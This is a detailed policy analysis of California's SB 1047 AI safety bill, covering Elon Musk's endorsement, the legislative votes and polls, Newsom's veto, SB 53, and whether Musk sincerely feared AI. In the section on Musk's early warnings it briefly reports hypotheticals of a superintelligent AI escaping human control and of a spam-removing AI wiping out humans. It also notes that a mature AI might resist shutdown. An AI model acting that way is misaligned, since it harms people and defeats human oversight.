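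Opponents would also have had simpler reasons to put more pressure on Anthropic than on Musk, even if they had admired both equally. xAI had hardly any business customers for Tan to warn in August, because it did not open an API to the public until that autumn. Critics who boycotted X would have lost their own audience. Anthropic was also a more dangerous opponent, because it had helped to rewrite the bill and had sent the governor a detailed assessment, while Musk had written a few sentences.

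Musk was more clearly protected from the EA label. The known critics of his post did not call him an effective altruist, although he had ties to the movement. In 2022 he recommended a book by William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, as "a close match for my philosophy", and he took advice from Hendrycks, whose center had EA funding. Tan had already used the label to dismiss other backers of the bill, and it was easy to apply to Anthropic. Several of the company's founders and early investors had EA ties, and Bankman-Fried's FTX had been one of its largest early investors.

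Musk's career made it hard for critics to portray him as a timid person who had read too much philosophy and wanted to slow technology down, so most of them attributed his support for the bill to financial self-interest. Opponents of the bill had made a similar charge against Hendrycks, who, according to Alexander, gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after they called it a conflict of interest. Musk could not respond the same way without giving up xAI.

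### The employees' letter and Casado's later remarks

On 9 September, while Newsom was considering the bill, current and former employees of the leading AI companies published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number of signatories at around 120, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put it at 113. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

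That last point is more credible because some of the signatories did such work for a living, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI. According to Tech.co, 37 of the signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill, 19 of them at Google DeepMind. About a third were therefore publicly contradicting their current employers. People who worry about AI were more likely to sign than their colleagues, so the letter is not evidence of what most employees thought, but it does show that not all of the companies' experts opposed the bill.

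Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, also signed. He took less of a risk than the signatories at Google DeepMind, because Musk had already endorsed the bill. The letter expressed the signatories' own views and did not commit xAI. Still, Keele would probably have had to help xAI comply with the law, and his signature is the best available sign that someone at the company other than Musk considered the bill's requirements acceptable.

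Casado, who had accused Musk in August of using the bill for his own ends, returned to the subject at a Fortune conference in December, after the veto. In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, Brice (2024) reported that Casado no longer wanted venture capitalists like himself to drive the debate, as he had with SB 1047, though he still thought he should have a voice in it. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said. He hoped that academics and technologists would advise lawmakers in future.

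Casado did not change his mind about the bill. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who appeared with him, counted 120 federal proposals on AI in the past year and another 600 in the states. Casado called SB 1047 the worst of them because it made developers liable for harm, which he considered a break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. Supporters fairly replied that negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. But SB 1047 would have added state penalties and duties that applied before any harm occurred, so Casado was right that it went further than existing law.

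By then Trump had won the election, and Musk had become one of his closest advisers. Trump planned to cut back Biden's executive order, while Musk had supported the strictest AI bill that any state legislature had passed. Brice reported that Casado was "cautiously optimistic" about what would follow. He said that anyone who claimed to know did not "really understand the players".

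## Whether the endorsement changed the votes or the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 two days after Musk posted his endorsement, and Newsom vetoed it 34 days after the post, so Musk could have influenced both decisions. But the legislature and the governor were under different pressures. Legislators were voting on a bill that had already passed the Senate almost without opposition, while Newsom had to choose between his party's legislators and some of its richest supporters.

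### The final votes

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and Fortune instead gave the count as 41–9, CalMatters (2024) as 48–15, and Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten as 49–15. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30–9, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, though Alexander gave that vote as 29–9.

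The 41–9 count was probably right when reporters recorded it. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, and members may add their votes later the same day if doing so doesn't change the result. Seven members on each side seem to have done so.

| Vote | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| Senate, 29 August | 30 | 9 | 1 |

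The best argument that Musk helped starts from that early count. If the bill had exactly the 41 votes it needed when the presiding officer announced the result, a few hesitant members could have decided it. Leading Democrats had come out against the bill in the preceding days. Shortly before the vote, an endorsement from the country's best-known technology entrepreneur gave hesitant members a way to answer that opposition.

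The final count makes it less likely that Musk's endorsement changed the result. The bill would still have passed the Assembly if seven of its 48 supporters there had not voted, so Musk would have had to win over at least eight of them. In the Senate, where a bill needs 21 votes, he would have had to win over at least ten. The members who added their votes late could also have voted earlier if the bill had needed them.

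The party breakdown is stronger evidence against an effect. Musk had endorsed Trump in July, so Republicans were the legislators most likely to listen to him. The Assembly divided as follows:

| Party | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The two Republicans who voted yes were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. Musk may have persuaded them, but both also broke with their party to side with the Democrats on other bills that day. Mathis voted for a privacy bill that 12 Republicans opposed, and Waldron was the only Republican to vote for a land-use bill.

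Republican opposition in the Senate grew between May and August. In May, only one senator of either party voted no, while seven were absent or did not vote, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. In August, three days after Musk endorsed the bill, nine senators voted no. Another roll call from that session on Open States lists nine Republican senators, so the August vote was almost certainly along party lines. At least eight of those nine Republicans had therefore not voted against the bill in May.

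The industry's campaign explains this change better than anything Musk did. Opposition had been growing in the Assembly's committees all summer, with votes of 8–0 in June, 9–1 in July and 11–3 in mid-August. Musk may have slowed this trend but did not reverse it.

No legislator appears to have cited Musk's post as a reason for a vote. The journal doesn't include speeches, so someone could have mentioned the post in passing during the debate. There was little time for that, since the Assembly took up the bill after 3:33 p.m. and finished by 3:48.

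Democrats, who supplied 46 of the 48 votes, had little reason to follow Musk. He was campaigning against their presidential candidate and had just attacked a law they had passed on gender identity in schools. There is also no sign that his post cost the bill support among them. The seven Democrats who voted no included Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley and had local reasons to oppose the bill.

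### What the polls can show

Musk could also have influenced legislators by making the bill more popular. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, polled Californians three times that summer. Allowing for sampling error, support was between 54 and 64 percent in July, between 60 and 70 percent in early August and between 66 and 74 percent in late August. The figures look like a steady rise that ended with Musk's endorsement.

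The rise between the last two polls, the only one that Musk could have caused, may not have happened at all. The middle of the range went from 65 to 70 percent, a difference of 5 points. The margins of error were about 5 and 4 points, and the margin for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4 points.

The true change could therefore have ranged from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 11. The increase over the whole summer, from 59 to 70 percent, is larger than the margin of error and was probably real if the questions were comparable. But more than half of that increase came before Musk took a position.

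The dates make an effect even less likely. The institute held its last poll on 25 and 26 August, and Musk posted his endorsement on the 26th. Many respondents had already answered by then, and few of the rest can have heard about it within hours.

Question wording affected the poll results far more than any endorsement did. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Alexander caricatured its question as asking whether people supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation. A gap of about 40 points between polls taken in the same summer is too large to be due to chance. Most voters do not follow state bills on AI, so they judged SB 1047 by the pollster's description.

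Supporters and opponents of the bill then agreed on neutral wording for a poll question, and 62 percent of respondents supported the bill while 25 percent opposed it. This is the best estimate of public opinion, but it can't show how much Musk's post changed that opinion, because nobody asked the same question before and after it.

According to Alexander, the joint poll found strong support among Republicans as well as Democrats. Republican legislators still voted against the bill. Even if Musk had made it more popular with Republican voters, that would not have won over the legislators.

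### What Newsom said before the veto

The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September. On 17 September he discussed it at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. He said he wanted rules that let companies take risks without being reckless, and he worried that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers. He distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said he could not "solve for everything".

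Opponents of the bill had made these arguments. The congressional letter and Pelosi's statement against the bill had cited Li's Fortune article about the danger to open-source software. Newsom's remarks, 12 days before the veto, made it look likely, though he did not say he would veto the bill.

### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

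Supporters found this hard to believe. Mowshowitz, who answered the message line by line on his blog, thezvi, thought it obvious that Newsom would not have been more likely to sign a bill that covered small models too. He quoted another supporter, Michael Cohen, who pointed out that Newsom could have called Wiener's office at any time to say that the bill did not go far enough. Alexander added that nobody on either side had wanted stricter rules for small models. Opponents had demanded that the bill spare small companies, and supporters had agreed.

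Newsom had a point about the bill's design. If a model that cost less than $100 million had proved dangerous, the legislature would have needed to pass a new law to cover it. That gap justified amending the bill, but it was a weak reason to leave the large models without rules as well.

He next objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a "high-risk" setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. Two Wall Street Journal reporters, whom Mowshowitz quoted, illustrated the point with a small model that might help run an electrical grid or process medical records and a large one that might answer customers' questions.

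Mowshowitz replied that the bill regulated whether a model was safe to release, not its functions, and that a company that had shown reasonable care could then offer the model for any purpose. He also argued that rules about use cannot stop deliberate misuse, because anyone who has a capable model can use it for a new purpose. Alexander made the same point with the example of al-Qaeda, which would be unlikely to obey a California law on how to use a model from Meta.

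Both sides were right about different dangers. Rules about use suit a hospital that relies on a faulty model, because the hospital can be inspected and fined. They do little to stop a terrorist, the kind of threat SB 1047 was written to address. Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, was also uneasy about Newsom's alternative. He feared that rules for every use of AI would burden ordinary businesses with paperwork. As an example, he cited state contractors, who already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

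Newsom's third argument was that any law had to be based on evidence, including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He mentioned the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, and his own agencies, which were studying threats to infrastructure. This was a fair reason for caution, since the science of testing models was new. But the tests the bill required would have produced some of the missing evidence.

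Newsom expressed concern for the industry only briefly in his veto message. He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public good. He did not repeat his remark about open-source developers.

Newsom also rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. The second point contradicted OpenAI's main objection to the bill.

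The veto message is therefore a poor guide to why Newsom vetoed the bill. At Dreamforce, he worried that the bill would burden small developers, but in the message 12 days later he complained that it left small models out. The two positions are compatible, because rules for large models could have indirectly hurt open-source developers. But Newsom never explained the connection, and if he had mainly wanted broader coverage, he would have had little reason to worry about a chilling effect.

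Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. The legislature could have overridden it with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate's 30 votes for the bill were enough, but the Assembly's 48 were short of the 54 required. Legislators let the 30 November deadline pass, and they had not overridden any governor's veto since about 1980.

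### Who had Newsom's ear

Newsom did not mention Musk in his veto message. The only supporter or opponent of the bill he mentioned was Wiener, whom he called "the author". The evidence for who influenced him therefore comes from public letters and reports about private conversations, and the letters are much better evidence.

Lofgren, Pelosi and others publicly argued against the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the Chamber of Commerce had also urged Newsom to veto it. Newsom described AI as "a technology still in its infancy", nearly the words Lofgren had used about AI safety research. The phrase is too common to prove that he took it from her, but he had received her letter and reached the same conclusion.

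The evidence of influence is clearest for Li. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that she would help lead the state's work on new AI rules, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Alexander complained that neither Li, in her article, nor the politicians who cited it had disclosed that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup. The investment was a conflict of interest, but it does not show that her view was insincere, since many academics without such ties also worried about the bill's effect on open-source AI.

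The reports about private lobbying concern Ron Conway, an investor worth about $1.5 billion. When opponents tried to remove Newsom in a 2021 recall election, Conway organised technology leaders against the recall and gave $200,000 of his own money, a donation that is on public record. According to Alexander, Conway also "apparently lobbied" against SB 1047. The evidence for the lobbying is reports that Alexander's anonymous sources, all supporters of the bill, found credible. The claim that Newsom was returning a favour is an inference, and Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway cared about the bill.

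He thought something similar was "probably" true of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and of Garry Tan. Tan opposed the bill publicly, but it is less certain whether either man pressed Newsom in private, or whether Newsom listened.

Alexander also repeated two even weaker theories about Pelosi. One was that her family's AI investments had influenced her, and the other was that she wanted to deny a success to Wiener, who might compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. He called both conspiratorial and offered no evidence that either motive had affected what she told Newsom. Pelosi represented San Francisco, where many technology investors live and donate, and that explains her position well enough.

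Even with the doubtful claims set aside, the opponents had ties to Newsom that Musk could not match. Pelosi and Lofgren were senior figures in his party, and Conway had helped him keep his job. Newsom had also known many of San Francisco's technology investors since his years as the city's mayor. The bill's supporters had favorable polls and the backing of the Hollywood actors' union SAG-AFTRA and eminent scientists. Musk added a famous name, but there is no sign that he called or wrote to Newsom about the bill.

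### Whether Musk was a liability

Musk's endorsement may have hurt the bill's chances with Newsom, because the two men were quarrelling in public. On 15 July 2024 Newsom signed the law on gender identity in schools that Musk and Wiener had clashed over. The next day Musk called the law "the final straw" and announced that SpaceX and X would move to Texas. Newsom replied that Musk had "bent the knee" to Trump, whom Musk had endorsed three days earlier.

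A second dispute began on 26 July, when Musk shared a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her campaign for president. Newsom wrote two days later that such manipulation should be illegal and promised to sign a bill against it within weeks. At Dreamforce on 17 September, the day he spoke about SB 1047, he signed three bills on deceptive AI content in elections. Musk promptly shared the advertisement again and accused him of violating the Constitution. On 2 October, three days after the veto, a federal judge temporarily blocked most of one of the laws.

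The quarrel was therefore at its height while Newsom was deciding. Newsom was also widely expected to run for president, and a Democrat with such plans had little to gain from agreeing with Trump's richest supporter. Musk's departure for Texas weakened his endorsement too. Newsom said he worried that California would lose AI companies, and Musk, who was already moving two companies out of the state, could do little to reassure him.

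The theory that Newsom vetoed the bill to spite Musk is weak. A veto could not distance Newsom from Trump's backers, because Andreessen and Horowitz, who had fought the bill, also supported Trump. If he had signed it, he could have cited the support of Hinton, Bengio, the actors' union and most of his party's legislators, and would hardly have needed to mention Musk.

Newsom also sided with Musk when he thought Musk was right. In October the California Coastal Commission, a state agency, opposed SpaceX's plan for more rocket launches, and some of its members criticised Musk's politics during the hearing. Newsom publicly backed Musk against the commission less than three weeks after the veto and during the presidential campaign, so he could evidently separate a decision from his opinion of Musk.

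Press reports of the veto mentioned Musk only briefly. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) noted that he and Anthropic had "cautiously supported" the bill and otherwise focused on Newsom's reasons. The opponents' access to Newsom and his fear of harming the industry are enough to explain the veto. A grudge against Musk may have made the decision slightly easier, but there is no evidence that Newsom would have signed the bill without Musk's post.

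### SB 53 and the laws of 2026

Newsom worked on a replacement, as he had promised. In their group's final report, published in June 2025, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes recommended that the state make AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, collect reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener built these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

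| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | All developers of such models | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, with a redacted copy published | Required and published |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | No general ban |
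| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

Both texts protect whistleblowers. SB 53 also brought back CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The California Legislature gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2027 to submit a plan for it.

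SB 53 casts more doubt on the veto message. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models, but he then signed a law with the same computing-power threshold and an added revenue threshold. It has no rules for the small, specialised models he had worried about, and its rules are the same whether a company uses its model in a hospital or to answer customers. He may have changed his mind after reading his experts' report, but more likely he had objected to the burdens of SB 1047 all along, since SB 53 left those out. SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety plan and follow it, but the state cannot punish them for failing to take reasonable care when they release a model.

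Musk's endorsement had no visible effect on SB 53. The law came out of a report led by one of SB 1047's best-known critics, and the parts it kept from SB 1047 were in that bill before Musk posted. His post may have helped keep attention on catastrophic risks, but so did Hinton, Bengio, the Hollywood actors and the bill's opponents. Newsom acknowledged that attention when he wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation".

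OpenAI changed its position over the next two years. In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, it asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state requirements by meeting federal or European commitments. A year later, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. That request clearly departed from the company's 2024 warning about a patchwork of state laws, though critics could suspect regulatory capture. Musk is unlikely to have caused the change, because he had been suing OpenAI since 2024 and the company had no wish to follow his lead.

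In September 2026 California returned to outside audits, the largest part of SB 1047 that SB 53 had dropped, with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Jerry McNerney, who introduced SB 813 in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to check AI systems, was not yet in the legislature when Musk wrote his post. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, originally as a state register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. She had voted for SB 1047, but her interest in it predated Musk's endorsement. The Assembly committee she chaired had examined and approved the bill, including its audits, in June 2024, two months before he endorsed it.

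## The case that Musk acted from a long-held fear of AI

Musk's endorsement probably didn't change the votes or the veto, but people still disagree about why he made it. The most generous explanation is his own, that he had long believed AI could be extremely dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and SB 1047 offered some of the regulation he wanted. The dates support this explanation. Musk publicly called for government oversight of AI in October 2014, more than a year before OpenAI existed and more than eight years before he founded xAI, so he cannot have been trying to hurt OpenAI or protect xAI at the time.

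### The first warnings and the founding of OpenAI

Emerj, a firm that studies AI in business, catalogued Musk's early statements on AI up to April 2017. It had noticed that most articles about Musk and AI repeated other articles, so it looked for recordings and posts by Musk himself. The earliest it found was a video from 12 April 2014, in which Musk voiced some worry about AI among jokes about the Terminator films. That June, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on the field. When the hosts asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he didn't know.

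He became more serious that August. He recommended *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines much cleverer than people could escape human control, and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In early October he told a Vanity Fair conference that a superintelligent machine with the goal of getting rid of spam email might get rid of humans because that was the best way to do it. The machine in this example does harm because its designers chose its goal badly, not because it hates people.

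Musk had already voiced alarm about AI, but his first known call for regulating it came on 24 October 2014, at a symposium at MIT. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes him as saying he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps at the national and international level. CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, whose advisory board Musk had joined some months before. At the symposium he also made his famous remark about the demon and described AI as possibly the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*.

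In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He also signed the institute's open letter in favour of such research. Neither the gift nor the letter was a request for rules. In March he told Robin Li, head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, that people should put "vastly more effort" into AI safety than into advancing AI, though he added that he was not against advancing it.

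Musk helped found OpenAI that December. He explained why at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against the company, describing a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) reported in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that Musk therefore wanted a "counterpoint" to Google. OpenAI was to be open source and non-profit because Google was neither.

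Musk gave this account under oath, but more than ten years after the event and in support of his own lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had wanted control of the organisation. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict is not evidence either way on whether Musk feared AI in 2015.

His statements from 2015 are better evidence. In October he gave a joint interview with Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, and named AI as one of three fields in which he might start another company. He thought that AI was full of problems but that "maybe not doing something is worse". In December he told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give as many people as possible access to it. Musk was clearly worried, but his solution at OpenAI's launch was a better AI laboratory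 whose work everyone could use, and he was not asking the government for anything.

### The calls for regulation from 2017 to 2023

In February 2017 Musk advised government representatives at a summit in Dubai to "pay close attention" to AI and to make sure researchers did not get carried away. He first argued for regulation in detail on 15 July 2017, when he spoke to the US National Governors Association. He said that AI threatened the existence of civilisation and was a rare case in which governments should regulate early, because after a disaster it would be too late.

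Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew exactly what they should cover. Musk answered that a public agency should first learn as much as it could about AI and then write rules. Bindu Reddy made the same objection to SB 1047 seven years later, and Musk could have answered her in the same way.

A month after the speech, he wrote on Twitter that nobody likes regulation, but that cars, planes, food and drugs are regulated because they can endanger the public, and "AI should be too". His only argument for SB 1047 in 2024 was almost identical. In February 2020 he wrote that all organisations developing advanced AI should be regulated, "including Tesla". So he accepted rules for one of his own companies four years before he accepted them for xAI. The Tesla post is some of the best evidence for his sincerity, because no bill was pending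 and he had no AI laboratory that needed to catch up with OpenAI.

Musk made three more public appeals in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had made AI a political subject:

- On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk was among its best-known signatories. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also asked for new regulatory authorities, outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI.
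- On 13 September he attended a closed meeting on AI that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the US Senate, had organised. Afterwards he told reporters that the industry needed a "referee" and that a regulatory agency would probably follow.
- On 1 November, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he asked for a third-party referee who could watch the leading companies and raise the alarm. He admitted that he did not know what fair rules would be, and said that insight had to come before oversight.

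All three called for government action, although only the letter asked for anything as strict as a ban. SB 1047 matched them fairly well. Its yearly audits would have had outsiders act as the referee Musk wanted, and its published safety protocols and incident reports would have provided the insight he sought. The bill would not have created the new agency he had expected, because the August amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division.

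The Senate meeting also shows that executives can support regulation in general and still oppose a specific bill. Schumer asked everyone in the room, including the heads of OpenAI, Google and Meta, whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and he reported that every hand went up. A year later all three companies opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it. He was one of the few executives who had said they favoured regulation and still did when a legislature was about to pass some.

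The record does not completely rule out self-interest. Tesla was recruiting AI engineers well before 2017, and an Emerj article noted that sceptics already suspected Musk of wanting to slow everyone else down. The article considered whether he wanted regulation to burden Google and Facebook, and called this "somewhat unlikely". That doubt was reasonable, because Musk had given $10 million to outside researchers and asked for rules that would cover his own business, which would have been an indirect way to compete with Google.

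### Whether Musk had advocated regulation for over 20 years

In the post that Fox Business quoted, Musk claimed to have advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, which would mean since August 2004 at the latest. The known record is less than half as long, starting with his talk at MIT nine years and ten months before he endorsed SB 1047. His wording there also counts against the claim, since someone who had already wanted regulation for ten years would hardly have said that he was "increasingly inclined" towards it.

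Musk may have been thinking of his student years. He often says that in college he made a list of what would most affect the future of humanity. In an October 2015 talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk’s Vision for the Future* (2015), he listed the internet, sustainable energy, life on other planets, genetics and AI. He described genetics and AI as "a little more dodgy" than the others because they could do great harm as well as good. He gave Altman the same five in Y Combinator's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* and said he had thought of them 25 years earlier.

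Older versions of the story leave out AI. In a June 2008 interview, which The Henry Ford published as *Transcript of a Video Oral History Interview with Elon Musk* (2009), Musk listed only the internet, sustainable energy and space. He named the same three fields in 2010 in Wharton Magazine's *He Won't Back Down*, and again in an interview with the online teacher Sal Khan, captioned by VoiceTube.

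A sceptic could conclude that Musk added AI to his memories after he started to worry about it. More innocently, the shorter lists may contain only the three fields that he was sure would do good and wanted to work in. Business Insider's *5 things Elon Musk believed would change the future of humanity* quotes a version in which he set those three apart. This explanation fits the 2010 interview, in which he spoke of areas he would have liked to work in, better than the 2008 one, in which he called the three the most important.

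The list would not support his claim in any case. A student can think that AI will be important, or even dangerous, without advocating regulation. Musk has also described private efforts. In 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about a meeting with President Obama, and in 2026 he testified that he had warned Obama about AI in 2015, according to Tech Times' *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026). But a meeting in 2015 came after the MIT speech, so it does not extend the record further back.

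Musk therefore roughly doubled the length of his record, unless he campaigned before 2014 without leaving a trace. That is a good reason not to rely on his memory of his own past. It does less to weaken the claim that he was sincere, because even within those ten years he asked for regulation before he had a rival laboratory.

### What the cost of the endorsement can show

Supporters of this reading also point out that Musk backed legal duties for xAI and annoyed his allies when he could have said nothing. People who accept trouble they could easily have avoided usually have a reason that matters to them.

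The same reasoning underlies what economists call a costly signal. Observers can learn something about a person's motive from an action if people with a different motive would not have thought it worth the sacrifice. Anyone can display concern when it requires no sacrifice, as with the raised hands in the Senate meeting. Judging the signal therefore requires knowing how large the sacrifice was and who else would have been willing to make it.

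The cost was smaller than it looks. xAI would have had to comply only if the bill became law, and Musk's post could hardly change the odds of that. Suppose that compliance would have cost xAI $20 million a year, and that the post raised the chance of the bill becoming law by one percentage point. The expected cost of posting was then

0.01 × $20 million = $200,000 a year,

which is very little for a company that had just raised $6 billion. The anger of his allies was certain to follow, but it was mild. By comparison, the $10 million he gave away in 2015 was a real expense with no obvious return, and so it is stronger evidence that he cared about AI safety.

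Musk's willingness to accept burdens on xAI is strong evidence that he was not only seeking applause, since he could have found more of that among his friends by opposing the bill. But he could have accepted those burdens either because he feared AI or because he wanted to restrain competitors. Someone who wanted to hold back OpenAI and Google would have accepted burdens on xAI if he expected theirs to be heavier.

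Mowshowitz relied on a different sign, Musk's admission that the decision was "a tough call." He thought that people who admit to being torn are usually sincere, whichever side they choose, and he applied the same rule to a mild opponent of the bill. There is some sense in this, because propagandists normally sound certain and the hedge made Musk's endorsement less persuasive. But the hedge also protected Musk by showing his allies that he understood their objections and by leaving him room to change his mind.

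### The part of Dan Hendrycks

Musk's general fear of AI does not explain why he endorsed this bill. Hendrycks, who helped draft it and also advised xAI, is the most likely link between Musk and the bill. Both roles are documented, so Musk had an adviser who knew the text far better than most people debating it.

What Hendrycks said to Musk about the bill is unknown. Scott Alexander wrote that Musk had always been interested in AI safety, but guessed (his word was "imagine") that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's decision to speak up about SB 1047. The maker of the SB 1047 documentary credited Hendrycks with more certainty but did not say how he knew. Neither cited Musk, Hendrycks or anyone who had heard them discuss the bill, so the two accounts do not confirm each other. Both may have been repeating what the bill's supporters generally assumed.

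The assumption is still reasonable, since a safety adviser would almost certainly mention such a bill to his client. If Hendrycks did persuade Musk, that would explain why Musk chose this bill and perhaps when he endorsed it, but not his fear of AI, which he had expressed nine years before Hendrycks started to advise him.

Critics can also use the connection against Musk. A company whose adviser helped write a law may understand it sooner than competitors do, and may have shaped it to suit itself. But Hendrycks had no shares in xAI, and nothing in the bill favoured the company.

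### The objections from xAI and from Trump

The most common objection is that Musk kept building what he said might kill everyone. He registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the Future of Life Institute published the letter asking other laboratories to pause. xAI had no model close to GPT-4, so a pause would not have held it back and would have given it time to catch up. The contradiction came up again at the 2026 trial, when Musk's lawyers wanted to question an expert about the risk of human extinction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited the testimony and said she found it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks.

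Musk answered this objection when he introduced xAI in July 2023. He said that he would pause the development of superintelligent AI if he could, but that this was not realistic, so he would try to build it well. He had made the same argument about founding OpenAI in 2015, and it is compatible with wanting a law that binds everyone.

Musk also has a theory of how to build AI well. In April 2023 he said that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, because they are an interesting part of it. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reported that at the trial he compared advanced AI to a very clever child. He said parents cannot control such a child once it has grown up, but they can try to teach it values such as honesty and care for humanity. Mowshowitz, who believed that Musk's fear was real, thought he was grasping at straws with the idea of a truth-seeking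 AI. Curiosity is a poor guarantee of safety, since scientists have killed many animals to study them.

These answers can explain why a frightened man would start an AI company, but not why he would run it without a written safety plan, which his main rivals had. Musk had also abandoned the structure he thought necessary in 2015, when he wanted a non-profit laboratory as an alternative to Google. xAI was a business, and by May 2024 it had given up its legal status as a benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose. Asked at the trial why he had not made xAI a charity, Musk replied, "For profit companies can be socially beneficial," which is true but was equally true of Google in 2015.

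The second objection concerns Musk's support for Trump, whose party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Musk had other reasons to prefer Trump, including immigration and government spending. But in March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 percent, and someone who really believed that should have ranked AI above those issues.

There are replies to this too. At the same event in March, Musk said that the likely benefits of AI outweighed the danger, and he may have doubted that either candidate would do much about the danger. People also seldom live by the probabilities they quote. Many smokers accept that smoking may well kill them, and few people would conclude that they are lying. These replies defend Musk's honesty, but they also suggest that his fear, although real, had only a limited influence on what he did.

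This leads to the view, proposed by a reader of Mowshowitz's blog, that Musk was sincere but inconsistent. The reader thought that people in the AI safety movement often overestimate how well other people's plans fit together. On this view, Musk's support for SB 1047 can be explained without a hidden strategy, by a belief he had never reconciled with his others.

Musk's ideas about how to make AI safe also suggest a long-held fear of it. In 2015 he wanted to spread the technology widely, and as late as March 2024 xAI published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, for anyone to download. From 2017 he wanted a regulator to oversee AI. By 2023 he was also relying on the AI's own character. Someone could combine these ideas, but they conflict in places. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall every copy, and if nobody can control a mature AI, the shutdown capability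 that SB 1047 required will not help for long. Musk is not known to have explained how he reconciled these ideas.

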